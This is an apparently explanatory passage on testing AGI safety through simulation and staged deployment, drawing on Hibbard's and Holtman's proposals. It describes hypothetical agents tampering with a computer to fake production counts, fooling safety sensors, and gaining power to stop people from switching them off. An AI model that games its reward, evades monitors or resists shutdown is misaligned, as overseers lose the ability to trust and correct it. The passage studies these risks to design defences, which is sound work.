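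Designers could add rival AGIs that inspect the agent's program, offer alliances and make threats. They would need to vary the rivals' strength, because Miller and colleagues expect an AGI's objective to change little if it is far stronger than everyone else, and to change somewhat if it faces a few powerful agents. They think AGIs with many close competitors might end up with nearly the same objective, one suited to survival. If they are right, the choice of an initial objective would matter much less in such a world than Hibbard's proposal assumes.

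### Starting with limited real use

Designers can find some of what a simulation leaves out by deploying the system in stages, giving it a small real task first and widening its powers as its record improves. In a typical first step, Holtman writes, developers train an agent in simulation until it is competent, then copy its memory into a physical system. Many developers then turn off learning, which keeps the agent closer to the version they tested but prevents it from correcting a mistaken model of the world.

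An AGI might begin by running the water supply of one small town. If the simulator omits an event that happens on 1% of days, the designers have a 97% chance of seeing it within a year of real use, but the simulator would never show it, even in a million simulated years. For an event that happens on one day in 10,000, the chance of seeing it within a year is only about 4%. A year without failures would put the daily failure rate below about 0.8%, and a year without failures in ten similar towns would put it below about 0.08%. Even at a rate of 0.08%, at least one of a thousand towns could have a failure on most days. Limited use is therefore good at exposing common problems, as OpenAI found when its staff tried a model built to work alone for long periods, but slow to rule out rare ones.

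Staged deployment also lets the designers reuse Hibbard's test. When they find a flaw, they can add the new observations to the simulated world and test a replacement objective there before uploading it.

The main weakness of this approach is that good behaviour at low stakes may not continue at high stakes. Holtman's factory shows how this can happen even if the agent keeps making decisions in the same way. The agent has an incentive to tamper with its computer and fake the count of finished cars. To limit this incentive, Holtman caps the reward at twice the expected production and sets the penalty for entering the computer's safety zone high enough to cancel the largest reward the agent could get.

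Suppose one factory makes 1,000 cars a day, each worth 1 to the agent, and the daily discount factor is 0.99. The agent could gain another 1,000 a day by faking production up to the cap of 2,000, which is worth 100,000 in total, so a penalty of 250,000 prevents it. If the designers then give the agent ten factories and raise the cap to match, but leave the penalty at 250,000, tampering is worth 1,000,000 and the agent does it. The designers would have had no warning of this from years of good behaviour in the first factory.

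The designers would have to adjust the penalty at every stage, which they can do through the terminal. Setting an enormous penalty from the start doesn't solve the problem. Holtman expects that a capable agent would then put all its resources into guarding the computer against natural disasters and possible attackers, and might endanger people who didn't intend to attack it.

Holtman also suggests a decoy: a button inside the factory, surrounded by the same kind of sensors that protect the computer. The agent earns a high reward for pressing the button without setting off the sensors, but any press also shuts it down. An agent that discovers how to fool the sensors would press the button first, and people would learn of the weakness while they could still fix it. The decoy reveals only weaknesses that both sets of sensors share, and it works only if the agent values the button more than anything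 it could gain by tampering with the computer.

Higher stakes can also make an agent more careful, as they did for some language models that researchers tested with increasingly large gambles. The hardest case to test is an AGI with enough power to stop people from using the terminal or switching it off. Until an AGI has that power, people can still intervene, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do once they couldn't.
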